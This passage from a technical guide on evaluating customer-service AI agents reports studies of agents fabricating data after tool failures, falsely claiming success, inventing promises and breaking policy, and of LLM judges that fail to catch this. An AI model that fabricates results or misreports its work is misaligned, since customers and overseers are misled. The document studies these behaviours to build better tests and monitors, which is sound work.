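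After an objection, the agent may revise its answer once, so a false alarm doesn't necessarily discard a correct answer. An early version of the check asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. It rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones, little better than chance.

The full Monitor cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. Of the answers the agent gave, the share that were wrong fell from 27.5% to about 16%. Part of the improvement came from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which watched each run once an error appeared and advised the agent, adding an average of 6.4 model calls per run. A code-only version cut fabrication to 13.4%.

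Most of the remaining errors occur on partial data, the case that matters most here. On partial data, the full Monitor lowered fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the code-only version didn't lower it at all. For order 7215, the code would add up the same ten prices, get $200 and approve the refund. The check also misread some tasks that asked for a converted total and rejected correct answers. With the check, Claude Haiku's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

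### Services that answer a different question

Detecting truncated or incorrectly filtered data requires information that the tool result doesn't contain. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* describes SilentGuard, a system that gets this information by sending the tool further queries. The researchers first tested how 15 public research APIs (interfaces through which one program sends requests to another) respond to plausible mistakes.

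Ten of the 15 APIs ignored a misspelled filter name, counted every record and reported success. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. An error that large might make someone suspicious, but few readers would question the count from iNaturalist, a site for wildlife sightings, which returned 18,185 instead of 11,212. Six of the 14 APIs that the researchers could test for page limits returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error. In all, 11 of the 15 APIs failed silently in at least one way.

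To measure what agents do with such results, the researchers built a separate benchmark using a catalogue of 400 records with known contents. Each of the 36 tasks was to count the records that met two or three conditions. The service returned only a number. Under each of six faults, such as ignoring the last condition, that number was usually wrong and stayed wrong on every retry. Without protection, seven open models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of faulted runs. This benchmark figure doesn't estimate how often the 15 public APIs mislead anyone.

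SilentGuard's main check uses simple arithmetic. For any two conditions A and B, where every record either meets B or doesn't:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose the shop made 200 refunds in June, 30 of them for kettles. A working system counts 30 kettle refunds and 170 others, which add up to 200. If the system ignores the product filter, it returns 200 for kettles and 200 for everything else. These add up to 400, twice the number of refunds made, so the harness can detect the error even if the true number of kettle refunds is unknown.

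### Warnings, permission to abstain and withheld values

The researchers compared several ways to act on a failed check.

| After a failed check | Wrong | Correct | "Cannot be determined" | Correct when no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warn, and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
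| Withhold the value | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

Warnings have a weak effect even though agents notice them. In an earlier version of the test, agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning but still reported the number.

The warning was far more useful when models were also allowed to abstain, but the effect varied by model, with wrong answers ranging from none to 59%. When no check flagged suspect results, 73.3% of answers were wrong, even though the prompt told models to be cautious and let them abstain.

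Withholding the count worked for every model. The harness removes the count, reports to the agent that the count failed a consistency check, and rejects any final count that hasn't passed one. No model gave more than 4% wrong answers under this rule.

The rule depends on the evidence behind it. The researchers also used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work, to decide which results to block. Given the answers to the extra queries, the judge cut wrong answers to 6.1%. Without that evidence, it left the figure at 70.8%, because a wrong count looks like a correct one.

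### The price of withholding

SilentGuard mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. Under faults, correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because some faults don't change the count but the harness withholds it anyway. For each correct answer lost, it prevented about five wrong ones. That is clearly worthwhile at the shop's prices, where preventing one silent failure saves as much as six needless handovers cost.

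Results were weaker on six new fault types that the researchers wrote after finishing the system. In tests of the harness alone, wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. All the remaining wrong answers came from faults whose outputs were consistent with each other. For example, a search that treats related words as the same word gives the wrong count every time, but its counts still add up.

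The share of tasks left unanswered depends on how often the tools fail. If a quarter of calls had these faults, SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks, with 3.3% of its answers wrong. Without it, agents would answer 90%, with 24.6% wrong.

An agent can recover from an error when the error message identifies the problem. On nine of the real APIs, the researchers gave agents documentation with one filter name wrong. With SilentGuard, wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.3% and correct ones rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. Almost all of the gain came from a simple check that compares each request with the API's published list of parameters. The check rejected the wrong name, so the agent could try another.

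Sending every request twice is a poor substitute. It helps with faults that clear by themselves, but on the real APIs it left 89.5% of answers wrong. In another benchmark, it repeated actions such as bookings and payments 2.36 times per run, which in the refund shop could mean paying a customer twice.

### Stronger models

Some of these numbers come from small or older models. Two of the four agents in Kaynar and colleagues' study ran on Llama 3.1, released in 2024. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* used Gemini 2.5 Flash for its main results, and SilentGuard's 74.0%, 18.2% and 1.7% are averages over seven open models. Newer models have the same problem, though the exact rates may differ.

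The SilentGuard researchers repeated part of their test on three versions of GPT-5.6. Without protection, these gave wrong counts in 59.0% to 89.4% of faulted runs, and Sol, which scored best on fault-free tasks, did worst. A warning cut Sol's wrong answers to 11.3%, but the other two still gave 36% and 45% wrong answers even with both a warning and permission to abstain. Withholding left at most 1.4% wrong. The researchers can't release the logs of the GPT-5.6 benchmark runs, so outsiders can't recheck them.

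False tool results also mislead strong models. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced correct facts in search results with plausible wrong ones. Fourteen models used the wrong fact in 68.0% of cases on average. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did so about half the time. They also abandoned 33% to 40% of the answers they had got right without searching.

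### What to fix first

The shop should start with results that look complete but aren't, since neither the honesty prompt nor the code check helped with those. The order lookup should return "10 of 14 items shown" rather than just a list of ten. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) tested this change on a research assistant for a historical archive, whose search tool reported "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 matched. Three recent models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered questions using the old wording and a version that gave the total. Unsupported claims about totals fell from 62% of answers to none with the new version. It also stated that the list was not exhaustive, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of giving the total. Even with clearer labels, agents still presented document numbers as scan numbers in 94% of answers where the two could be confused.

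The harness must then deliver that information to the model. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) studied an agent whose harness cut long tool results at a fixed length, affecting 3,827 of 11,189 results. In those results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in 4.7%, because the harness removed whatever came last. An order lookup should therefore return the item total first, and the harness should cut between whole records and include a notice that the result was cut. In a controlled test, the agent still found the right answer but needed 28% to 43% more tool calls. It had another way to get the answer, which a refund agent with a single order lookup lacks.

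The next fix is to separate errors from data. The invented "platform crisis" in Wu's case started with an error message in a channel meant for data. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* found that no answers were dishonest when the tool reported its status as "error", but 45.3% were when it reported "ok" and returned a "redacted" placeholder instead of the value. Empty results need the same care, because a tool can return the same empty result when no orders match and when it fails to interpret the filter.

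*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent deliberately faulty requests to commercial APIs from 27 vendors. When the API's machine-readable description stated the rule that a request broke, all 111 faulty requests got an honest error. When the rule appeared only in prose, 44 of 61 failed silently. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, the company whose software checked the requests and raised almost all of the honest errors. One people-search service returned 28,417 records for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president". In 94 runs that ended with an empty result, agents told the user that nothing existed 41% of the time. In eleven runs the agent tried other search terms first, but none of them found the records. Models got one parameter wrong in all 88 attempts. After the researchers listed the allowed values in the machine-readable description, that parameter caused no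 failures in 89 attempts. The shop can likewise list the allowed values for its order lookup and reject anything else with a message that names them.

Permission to abstain comes after these two repairs because it helps only when the agent has some sign of trouble. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* found that none of nine popular agent frameworks told the model what to do when a tool fails. Adding an instruction to begin each answer with a line giving the retrieval status as "OK" or "FAILED" reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%. With instructions to check the result but no named way to report failure, the rate was between 4.5% and 6.5%. Every tool result in the test was unusable, so the test can't show how often the status line would make an agent reject good data. The shop can measure this by trying the line on working tools too and counting the extra handovers.

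If a value triggers a payment, the harness should withhold any result that fails an exact check, regardless of the prompt's instructions. After each repair, the tester can rerun the same tasks with the same faults, and later add them to the fixed test set.

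## Checking a claim of success against what actually happened

At the end of a fault-injection test, a tester sorts the runs into correct results, honest failures and silent failures. A fixed test set needs the same sorting every time it is used, often for hundreds of runs, so a program usually does it. Since a silent failure reads like a success, the program needs evidence other than the agent's closing message.

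### Five ways to grade a finished run

The table lists the usual methods, from strongest to weakest.

| Method | What the grader compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State check | The records after the run with the records the task should have produced | Ignores how the agent got there and what it told the customer |
| Recomputation | The agent's figure with one that code works out from the full source data | Works only where a formula gives the answer |
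| Reference answer | The agent's answer with a stored correct one | Rejects correct answers that nobody foresaw, and goes out of date |
| LLM judge | The transcript with a description of good work | May believe a convincing account of something that never happened |
| Agent's own report | Nothing | Counts every silent failure as a success |

Recomputing an answer correctly requires complete data. For order 7215, a grader that can read the whole test database adds up all fourteen prices, not just the ten that the lookup returned, and gets $280.

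Some tasks change no records. If a customer asks how long they have to return a coat, a state check can confirm only that the agent left the database alone, so the grader has to compare the agent's reply with the stored answer, "60 days". Qualities such as tone or clarity have to be graded by an LLM judge or a person.

### A state check for one refund

For the kettle in order 4471, the grader copies the test database before the run and again afterwards. *Veritas* (2026), which describes software that writes such checkers, gives them the same material on one benchmark: the messages and the database before and after. The refund check then has four steps:

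1. List the refunds that exist after the run but not before. There should be exactly one.
2. Check that it belongs to order 4471, is for $38.00, and goes to the card that paid.
3. Check that the payment service accepted it.
4. Set that refund aside and compare everything else in the two copies. Nothing else should differ.

The test case for the coat in order 6038 fails at step 1, whatever the agent wrote to the customer. An agent that refunds the kettle and also cancels the customer's other order fails at step 4. For the customer who writes on day 75, the correct result is two identical copies.

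*Task-State Governance* (2026) calls the two parts of this check target satisfaction and non-interference. The check for target satisfaction must show that the change happened during the run. Otherwise, an agent could do nothing and get credit for a refund that was already there.

Step 4 needs a list of fields for the grader to ignore, such as timestamps and log entries, because these change in every run. Correct runs fail if the list is too short, but a harmful change can go undetected if it is too long.

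The check also has to read the right records. *StateAct* (2026) describes a checker that sees the task and the machine but none of the agent's messages. The checker rejects evidence found only in a side file the agent created. In the shop, a ticket note in which the agent wrote "refund issued" would be just as worthless as evidence.

Coded checks agree well with human graders. In *OpenComputer* (2026), human annotators graded 120 computer tasks that agents had completed. A coded check of the application's state matched their verdicts on 113 tasks, and an LLM judge working from the agent's actions and screenshots matched them on 95.

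### How many reported successes were false

Advani used state checks to count false successes in 9,876 customer-service runs. The runs came from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an agent for something like a refund or a flight change. The agents used models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The state check passed 8,146 runs and failed 1,730. Advani then sorted the failures by the wording of the closing message, counting phrases such as "has been processed" as claims of success, and admissions of failure or handovers to a person as honest failures. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

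| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes, share of failures | Honest failures, share of failures | False share of apparent successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 7% |

The last column follows from the others, and it matters most to a customer who has just read that the job is done:

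false share = false successes ÷ (true successes + false successes) = 616 ÷ 8,762 ≈ 7%

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the result independently, which may be why so few false claims went uncaught there. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because telecom produced just 15 false successes and differs from the other domains in other ways.

The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely by model, with 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to generate reasons why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

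The labelling rule requires a failed state check and a confident message, so it can't distinguish an agent that did nothing from one that did the wrong thing. Some of the 616 cases may therefore be silent failures of another kind.

Advani's second benchmark, AppWorld, doesn't require interpreting an agent's wording. Its agents use simulated apps for shopping, payments and email, and write "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish. Among 1,879 failed runs that recorded a status, 1,425 (75.8%) claimed success. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani also left out runs that stopped without a status, and two agent designs that never wrote "fail". The result confirms that false success isn't a product of the word rules, but 75.8% is a poor estimate for a current agent.

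### Why the judges missed them

Advani asked five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to read tau2-bench runs and decide whether the agent had completed the task. Each model also gave its confidence, which Advani converted into a score for how suspicious the run looked.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measured how well the judges detected false successes. It is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. None of the five prompt styles tested, which included a checklist and an instruction to go through the run turn by turn, produced a score above 0.64. Giving judges the benchmark's own task specification didn't help either.

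Advani thinks the judges mistook confident wording for completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs that ended by claiming success 0.27 to 0.36 less suspicious than runs that ended by admitting failure, regardless of the outcome.

Wording can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.64 after Advani removed the closing message, and the best score with all the agent's prose removed was 0.605. A judge without access to the records has to infer from the conversation what they should contain, which is hard even without persuasive wording.

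Advani also reports a best AUROC of 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is weak evidence against the judges because the test compared false successes with honest failures and included no true successes. The agent had failed its task in every case, so even a perfect judge of task completion would have had no basis for ranking one group above the other.

### A simple text classifier

For tau2-bench, Advani trained a classifier that is much cheaper than a judge, using the words and word pairs in runs with known outcomes. On tasks it hadn't seen, it reached an AUROC of about 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge at the same flag rate. Half of the classifier's flags were correct.

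The judge's flags were correct 58% of the time, slightly more often than the classifier's, but that figure is raised by its test set, where nearly half the runs were false successes. In the full benchmark, about 70 of every 1,000 apparent successes are false. Given 1,000 such runs, the classifier would flag 100 and find about 50 of the 70 false successes. At its measured error rates, the judge would flag about 80 and find 9.

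If the classifier worked as well in the refund shop as in the benchmark, it would flag 92 of the week's 920 finished requests and find about 14 of the 20 silent failures. Inspecting those 92 requests at $4 each would cost $368 and save about 14 × $120 = $1,680, whereas inspecting all 920 cost more than it saved. Only about one flag in seven would be right, because silent failures are rarer in the shop.

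The classifier learns how false successes are worded in one setting. Its AUROC fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest version's AUROC back to 0.83. The shop would need state checks or human inspectors to supply those examples, so the classifier can help choose which runs to inspect but can't replace inspection.

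### Stronger judges and judges with access to records

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 new episodes in the airline and retail parts of tau2-bench. An LLM judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of them, but agreed with the state check on only 56.2%. In 11 episodes, people confirmed that the agent had changed records when the policy required it to refuse, for example by cancelling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on what it was given to read.

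A stronger judge still passed six of the 11 episodes it should have failed. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes. Im compared the judges with a simple rule that checks only whether the task called for a change and whether one happened. The rule caught all 11, but it would also pass a $200 refund when $280 was due, so it is a minimum standard for a grader and can't replace the four-step check.

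*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a better result with a small open model, Qwen 2.5 14B, as the judge. Mohammadi built a simulated refund desk with a written procedure, then introduced single faults into runs that followed it perfectly. Some faults, such as a refund without an eligibility check, left the customer's message unchanged. When shown every step and told to check each one, the judge flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

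Advani's turn-by-turn prompt had produced no such gain. One likely reason for the difference is that Mohammadi's runs followed a fixed six-step script, which made departures easy to spot. In 60 runs where a real model drove the agent, a rule checker found 13 faulty runs, and the step-checking judge flagged six of them.

The same judge did badly on the message itself, passing 41 of 50 runs in which the reply contained an invented promise. In one of them, the agent wrote that it had also cancelled a subscription, although no record mentioned one. The judge checked all six steps, found them correct, and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92.

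Another approach lets the judge look things up. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restored the final state of each run and let the judge query files, databases or office documents. It scored judges with F1, which combines the share of approvals that are right with the share of good runs that the judge approves. Access to tools raised the average score of two models by about 13 points, to 72 and 77 out of 100. Most of the gain came from office documents and web search. On database tasks, the closest to a refund, GPT-5 mini gained 1.8 points to reach 67, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 6.4 to reach 73. For comparison, a judge that approves everything scores 67 if half the runs are good.

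Newer models still make many mistakes when judging runs of long computer tasks. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), GPT-5.5 averaged 68.6% accuracy across good and bad runs when it judged from a single prompt, and 80.9% when it worked as an agent. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 76.0%. It judged one run successful even though the agent had posted to an all-staff channel without being asked.

A judge with tools should also be able to decline to give a verdict. The verifier in *VeriCUA* (2026) can answer "abstain" when it hasn't found enough evidence, and the shop could send those runs to a person. These results give no reason to use a judge where code can read the records. When the shop has to use a judge, the results support giving it every step, a specific question and access to the database.

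### What a correct final state can hide

Suppose the agent refunds $38.00 for the kettle without checking who is asking. The payment records look right and the state check passes, even though a stranger who knew the order number could have triggered the same refund.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for such problems in successful runs on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They gave GPT-5 the policy, the expected actions and the full transcript, and had it check whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to do, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Between 27% and 78% of the runs counted as successes failed at least one of these checks, depending on the agent.

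On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded in 68% of runs and Kimi-K2-Thinking in 61%. After Cao and colleagues excluded runs with violations, Mistral fell to 16% and Kimi to 27%, putting Kimi ahead.

A review of all 131 flagged airline runs confirmed about 94% of them. That is much better than the result for Advani's judges, but it measures something different: how often the judge was right when it objected, not how many violations it missed. The judge also had the list of expected actions, which a business running a live agent wouldn't have.

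The 27% to 78% range counts all violations equally, including minor ones. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 tau2-bench runs with a perfect score, all by the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In some of these runs, the violation was that the agent added two prices itself when its instructions required a calculator tool.

State checks can also mark correct work as failed. Cao and colleagues found tau-bench tasks whose answer key left out a legitimate way to help the customer. They also found accidental successes, in which the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could act. If tau2-bench has similar flaws, its answer key may have wrongly rejected some of Advani's 616 runs. The shop should read a sample of failed runs before relying on its own answer key.

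For code, the usual equivalent of a state check is to run the tests. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) examined 1,030 runs in which coding agents had to write secure code or repair known weaknesses. They ran security checks on code that had passed its functional tests, reviewed the suspicious cases by hand, and confirmed 170 silent failures, about one run in six. In 48% of these the agent had left out a necessary protection, in 31% it had introduced a new weakness, and in 21% its protection was inadequate.

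In one task, a program built a system command from user-supplied text, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. Every test passed because the tests contained only harmless text. In the confirmed cases, other language models acting as reviewers also failed to stop the bad code.

All seven agent frameworks in the study ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and every task concerned security, so the one-in-six rate won't carry over to ordinary work by current agents. The count also excludes weaknesses that the automatic security checks missed.

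The remedy in both settings is to add checks for what the final state can't show. Mohammadi wrote eight rules for the refund desk, including one that requires an eligibility check before any refund. The rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two, with no false alarms on the clean runs. A stricter rule that fixed the order of the calls caught all 50 faults of one of the missed types, but also flagged 27 of 47 real runs that the other rules had passed. The shop should therefore make rules only for steps whose order matters, such as confirming the customer's identity before sending money.

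### Validating a judge against human labels

The shop will still need an LLM judge for some checks in its test set, such as whether a refusal explains the return policy correctly. Before relying on the judge, the shop needs to compare its grades with the grades people gave the same runs.

Im had two people independently label 120 episodes by answering three questions: whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether its decision to change the records was right. Separate questions help because an agent can handle a task correctly and still break the policy. The labellers in the shop should open the payment records and decide before they see the judge's verdict.

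A random sample of 250 finished requests from the original week would contain only about five silent failures, which is too few. The shop can add more from its fault-injection tests and from runs that failed a state check. Suppose it then has 200 good runs and 50 silent failures, and the judge approves 190 of the good runs (95%) and 30 of the silent failures (60%).

These two rates are more informative than overall agreement. In the original week, a judge that approved all 920 finished requests would agree with the truth 98% of the time and find nothing. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives a real example, in which an LLM judge and a coded check agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs. The judge approved 6.4% of answers and the code 20.9%, so they would have agreed on about 75.4% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement beyond that:

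kappa = (0.776 − 0.754) ÷ (1 − 0.754) ≈ 0.09

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Im's judge almost always repeated its verdicts, but that consistency does not prove the verdicts were accurate.

At these two rates, the judge's score would also change little as silent failures increased. In the original week, the judge would approve 95% of the 900 good requests and 60% of the 20 bad ones, or 94.2% of the total. In the worse week, with silent failures up from 20 to 60, it would approve 92.8%, a drop of 1.4 points.

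*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring the two rates on human-labelled runs and using them to correct the score. The standard correction is:

true share of good runs = (approved share − 0.60) ÷ (0.95 − 0.60)

This correction turns 94.2% back into 97.8% and 92.8% into 93.8%, the correct rates. But the shop estimated the 95% from only 200 runs, so it could easily be off by three points. Dividing by 0.35 turns that into an error of more than eight points, twice the drop the shop wants to detect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises publishing both rates and a confidence interval with the result. A judge whose two rates are this close together needs a better prompt or better evidence before anyone uses its scores.

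Mohammadi adds a test that uses pairs of runs, one clean and one with a single fault. In four fault categories, a judge that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults, but it flagged the clean counterparts exactly as often because those faults didn't alter the reply. A smaller model flagged 99% of all faults and all 100 clean runs. The difference between the two flag rates, which measures how well a judge separates faulty runs from clean ones, was about zero in both cases.

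Even a perfect record on clean runs is weak evidence unless the sample is large. With no false alarms in 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that at that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, barely more than half of the step-checking judge's flags would be correct.

Validation of a judge applies to one version of the agent. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, kept the judges fixed and compared successive versions of coding agents. The judges wrongly accepted more failed code from the more capable agents. When Li corrected a new version's score using the judges' error rates on the old one, the error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. In a customer-service comparison, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a habit that the state check did not measure.

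After each change to the agent, the shop should therefore have people label new runs from both versions on the same tasks. The judge won't save much of that work. Li found that adding the judge's verdicts to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the uncertainty by only 5%. A new judge model needs the same validation, even if the agent hasn't changed.

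## Building a fixed test set that can show drift

Once the refund shop can grade runs reliably, it can build the set of tasks it will grade every week. Any later correction to the set makes new scores hard to compare with earlier ones, so the shop puts most of its care into the first version.

### From customer requests to a baseline

The shop doesn't need 200 tasks on the first day. Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures, because early changes to an agent usually have effects large enough for a small set to show. A mature agent tends to change by smaller amounts, which take more tasks to detect. The procedure is the same at either size:

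1. Sample real requests. Draw them at random from a few months of logs, not from complaints, and replace names, addresses and card numbers with invented ones.
2. Add past failures. The missing coat refund in order 6038 becomes a task, and so does every later incident.
3. Write down the correct end state for each task before the agent attempts it.
4. Have a second person work out the right result independently from the customer's message, the order and the policy.
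5. Freeze the tool data, including the policy page, any planned faults and the date.
6. Give the tasks, data, answers and graders a single version number.
7. Run the whole set several times while the agent is working properly, and keep the results as the baseline.

The shop needs to include a sample of ordinary work as well as past failures, because Wu found that tests built from old incidents rarely anticipate new ones. The frozen test suite in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) combines core workflows with previously observed failures for the same purpose. Anthropic recommends that the team responsible for an incident write the test for it.

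Each task needs exactly one correct end state. If a customer has bought two kettles and writes that "the kettle" is cracked, the agent could refund either one, and the task would pass or fail by luck. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had a language model play the customer, with instructions that specified the customer's identity, wishes and preferences so that the policy allowed only one outcome. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected every task the agent rarely or never solved. When they reviewed 40 failed runs by GPT-4o, they traced four to typos or ambiguities in the instructions. A shop that uses a simulated customer also needs to keep using the same version of the model that plays the customer, because a change in that model could look like drift in the agent.

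Anthropic's standard for the second person's check is that two experts would independently agree on whether a run passed. Anthropic also recommends a reference solution, a known correct result that passes every grader. For the kettle, a tester issues the $38.00 refund by hand in the test copy and confirms that the state check accepts it. Mistakes in graders and tasks can change scores substantially. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce research results, partly because a grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed the errors and used a less restrictive harness.

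The test copy needs a fixed clock as well as frozen data, which is easy to forget. If the kettle arrived on 1 March and the agent reads today's date, the right answer changes after 30 April, when the 60-day return window closes. The test software should also restore a clean copy before every run, because Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the history of earlier attempts. While the data stays fixed, every test uses the agent that customers are getting that day, with the same model, system prompt and harness.

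The version number has to cover the graders because a new grader can change the score even when the agent hasn't changed. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a release of tau2-bench that changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Liu regraded 800 saved runs under the new criteria without rerunning any agents. The verdict changed in 77 runs, in both directions, and the changes in individual models' scores ranged from −7 to +2.5 points. In the shop's set, a seven-point fall would mean 14 fewer tasks passed, about the same as a serious decline in the agent would cause.

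A grader can also fail to run. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of agents, one general-purpose agent often ended its airline conversations in a way that never triggered grading. Liu found that HAL had graded only 51% of that agent's runs and recorded the rest as failures. Grading every run raised its accuracy from 30% to 43%. In the shop, a harmless change to how the agent ends conversations could also prevent grading, so each test report should state how many of the 200 tasks were graded.

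### What each group of tasks detects

The shop divides its 200 tasks into four groups. In the baseline, the agent passes 180 of them on average.

| Group | Tasks | Baseline passes | Example | What a fall suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine requests | 80 | 78 | The cracked kettle in order 4471 | Something basic has broken, such as the prompt, a tool or the model service |
| Policy edge cases | 50 | 42 | A return on the last permitted day; a gift that somebody else paid for | The agent applies the rules less accurately |
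| Faulty tools | 40 | 32 | The lookup returns ten of fourteen items | The agent more often accepts bad data or invents a result |
| Decline or hand over | 30 | 28 | A return request on day 75; a refund request from somebody other than the buyer | The agent pays out or promises things it shouldn't |

A task with a faulty tool can have two correct results. If the payment service works on the second attempt, the agent should complete the refund. If the service stays down, the agent passes by putting the case in the staff queue.

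This mix is deliberately different from the shop's traffic. If 3% of live requests hit a tool fault, a random sample of 200 would contain about six of them, too few to show a change, so the set has 40. Because the mix is different, a score of 90% on the set doesn't mean that 90% of customers get the right result.

The decline tasks need extra care because an agent that has stopped working also leaves the payment records unchanged. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing passes 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks. The shop can keep such an agent from passing by requiring a reply that gives the reason for each refusal and an entry in the staff queue for each handover.

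Each test case that the agent should refuse should also have a matching case that differs in one fact and that it should approve. For example, the agent should refuse the coat buyer if she writes on day 75 but pay her if she writes on day 55. Together, the two cases can show whether the agent has become too strict or too generous. While testing web search in Claude, Anthropic learned that test sets need both kinds of case. A set that checks only whether the agent searches when it should can lead developers to build an agent that searches for almost everything.

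The shop should chart each group separately, since the total can hide a drop in one group. Suppose a new model passes 80 routine tasks, 44 edge cases and 30 decline tasks, but only 26 of the faulty-tool tasks instead of 32. The total is still 180. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) saw a similar pattern in *Test Before You Deploy*, when they gave 25 coding prompts to several Claude models. Results on the database and authentication tasks stayed stable across models, while results on tasks that required a strict data format got worse in some newer models. The experiment was small and partly graded by hand, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no principled way to show that a set covers everything important.

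Individual tasks are too fine a measure, since a single failure may be chance. *CASPER* (2026) adopts the argument that language-model systems should be tracked by groups of related cases, rather than by single cases or one overall score.

### How hard the tasks should be

A task the agent always passes and a task it always fails give the same result every week, but only the first can reveal that something has broken. Results on tasks it sometimes passes respond to smaller changes, but they also vary more by chance.

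*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) describes a model from educational testing in which one run of a task gives p(1 − p) units of information about an agent's ability, where p is the probability that the agent passes. The information is highest, at 0.25, for a task the agent passes half the time. It falls to half that at pass rates near 15% and 85%, and to about 0.02 at 98%.

By this measure, the shop should use mostly medium tasks. But the model represents a general loss of ability, which affects medium tasks most. A server fault or a careless prompt edit may instead spoil a share of runs at every difficulty. The table compares the two kinds of decline over 200 runs at each difficulty, for example 20 tasks run ten times each.

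| Normal pass rate | Normal passes | Typical chance variation | After a slight loss of ability | After a fault that spoils one run in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 196 | ±2 | 195 | 176 |
| 50% | 100 | ±7 | 90 | 90 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here the slight loss of ability lowers the odds of success from 50:50 to 45:55 on a medium task, and by the same proportion on an easy one. Medium tasks lose ten passes from either the loss of ability or the fault, a little more than their usual chance variation. Easy tasks lose hardly any passes from the loss of ability but 20 from the fault, ten times their usual variation. A good test set therefore needs both medium and easy tasks.

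Ndzomga kept only tasks that agents passed between 30% and 70% of the time, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% while largely preserving the ranking of agents. The smaller set is suited to comparing agents, but Ndzomga recommends keeping the full set for monitoring drift.

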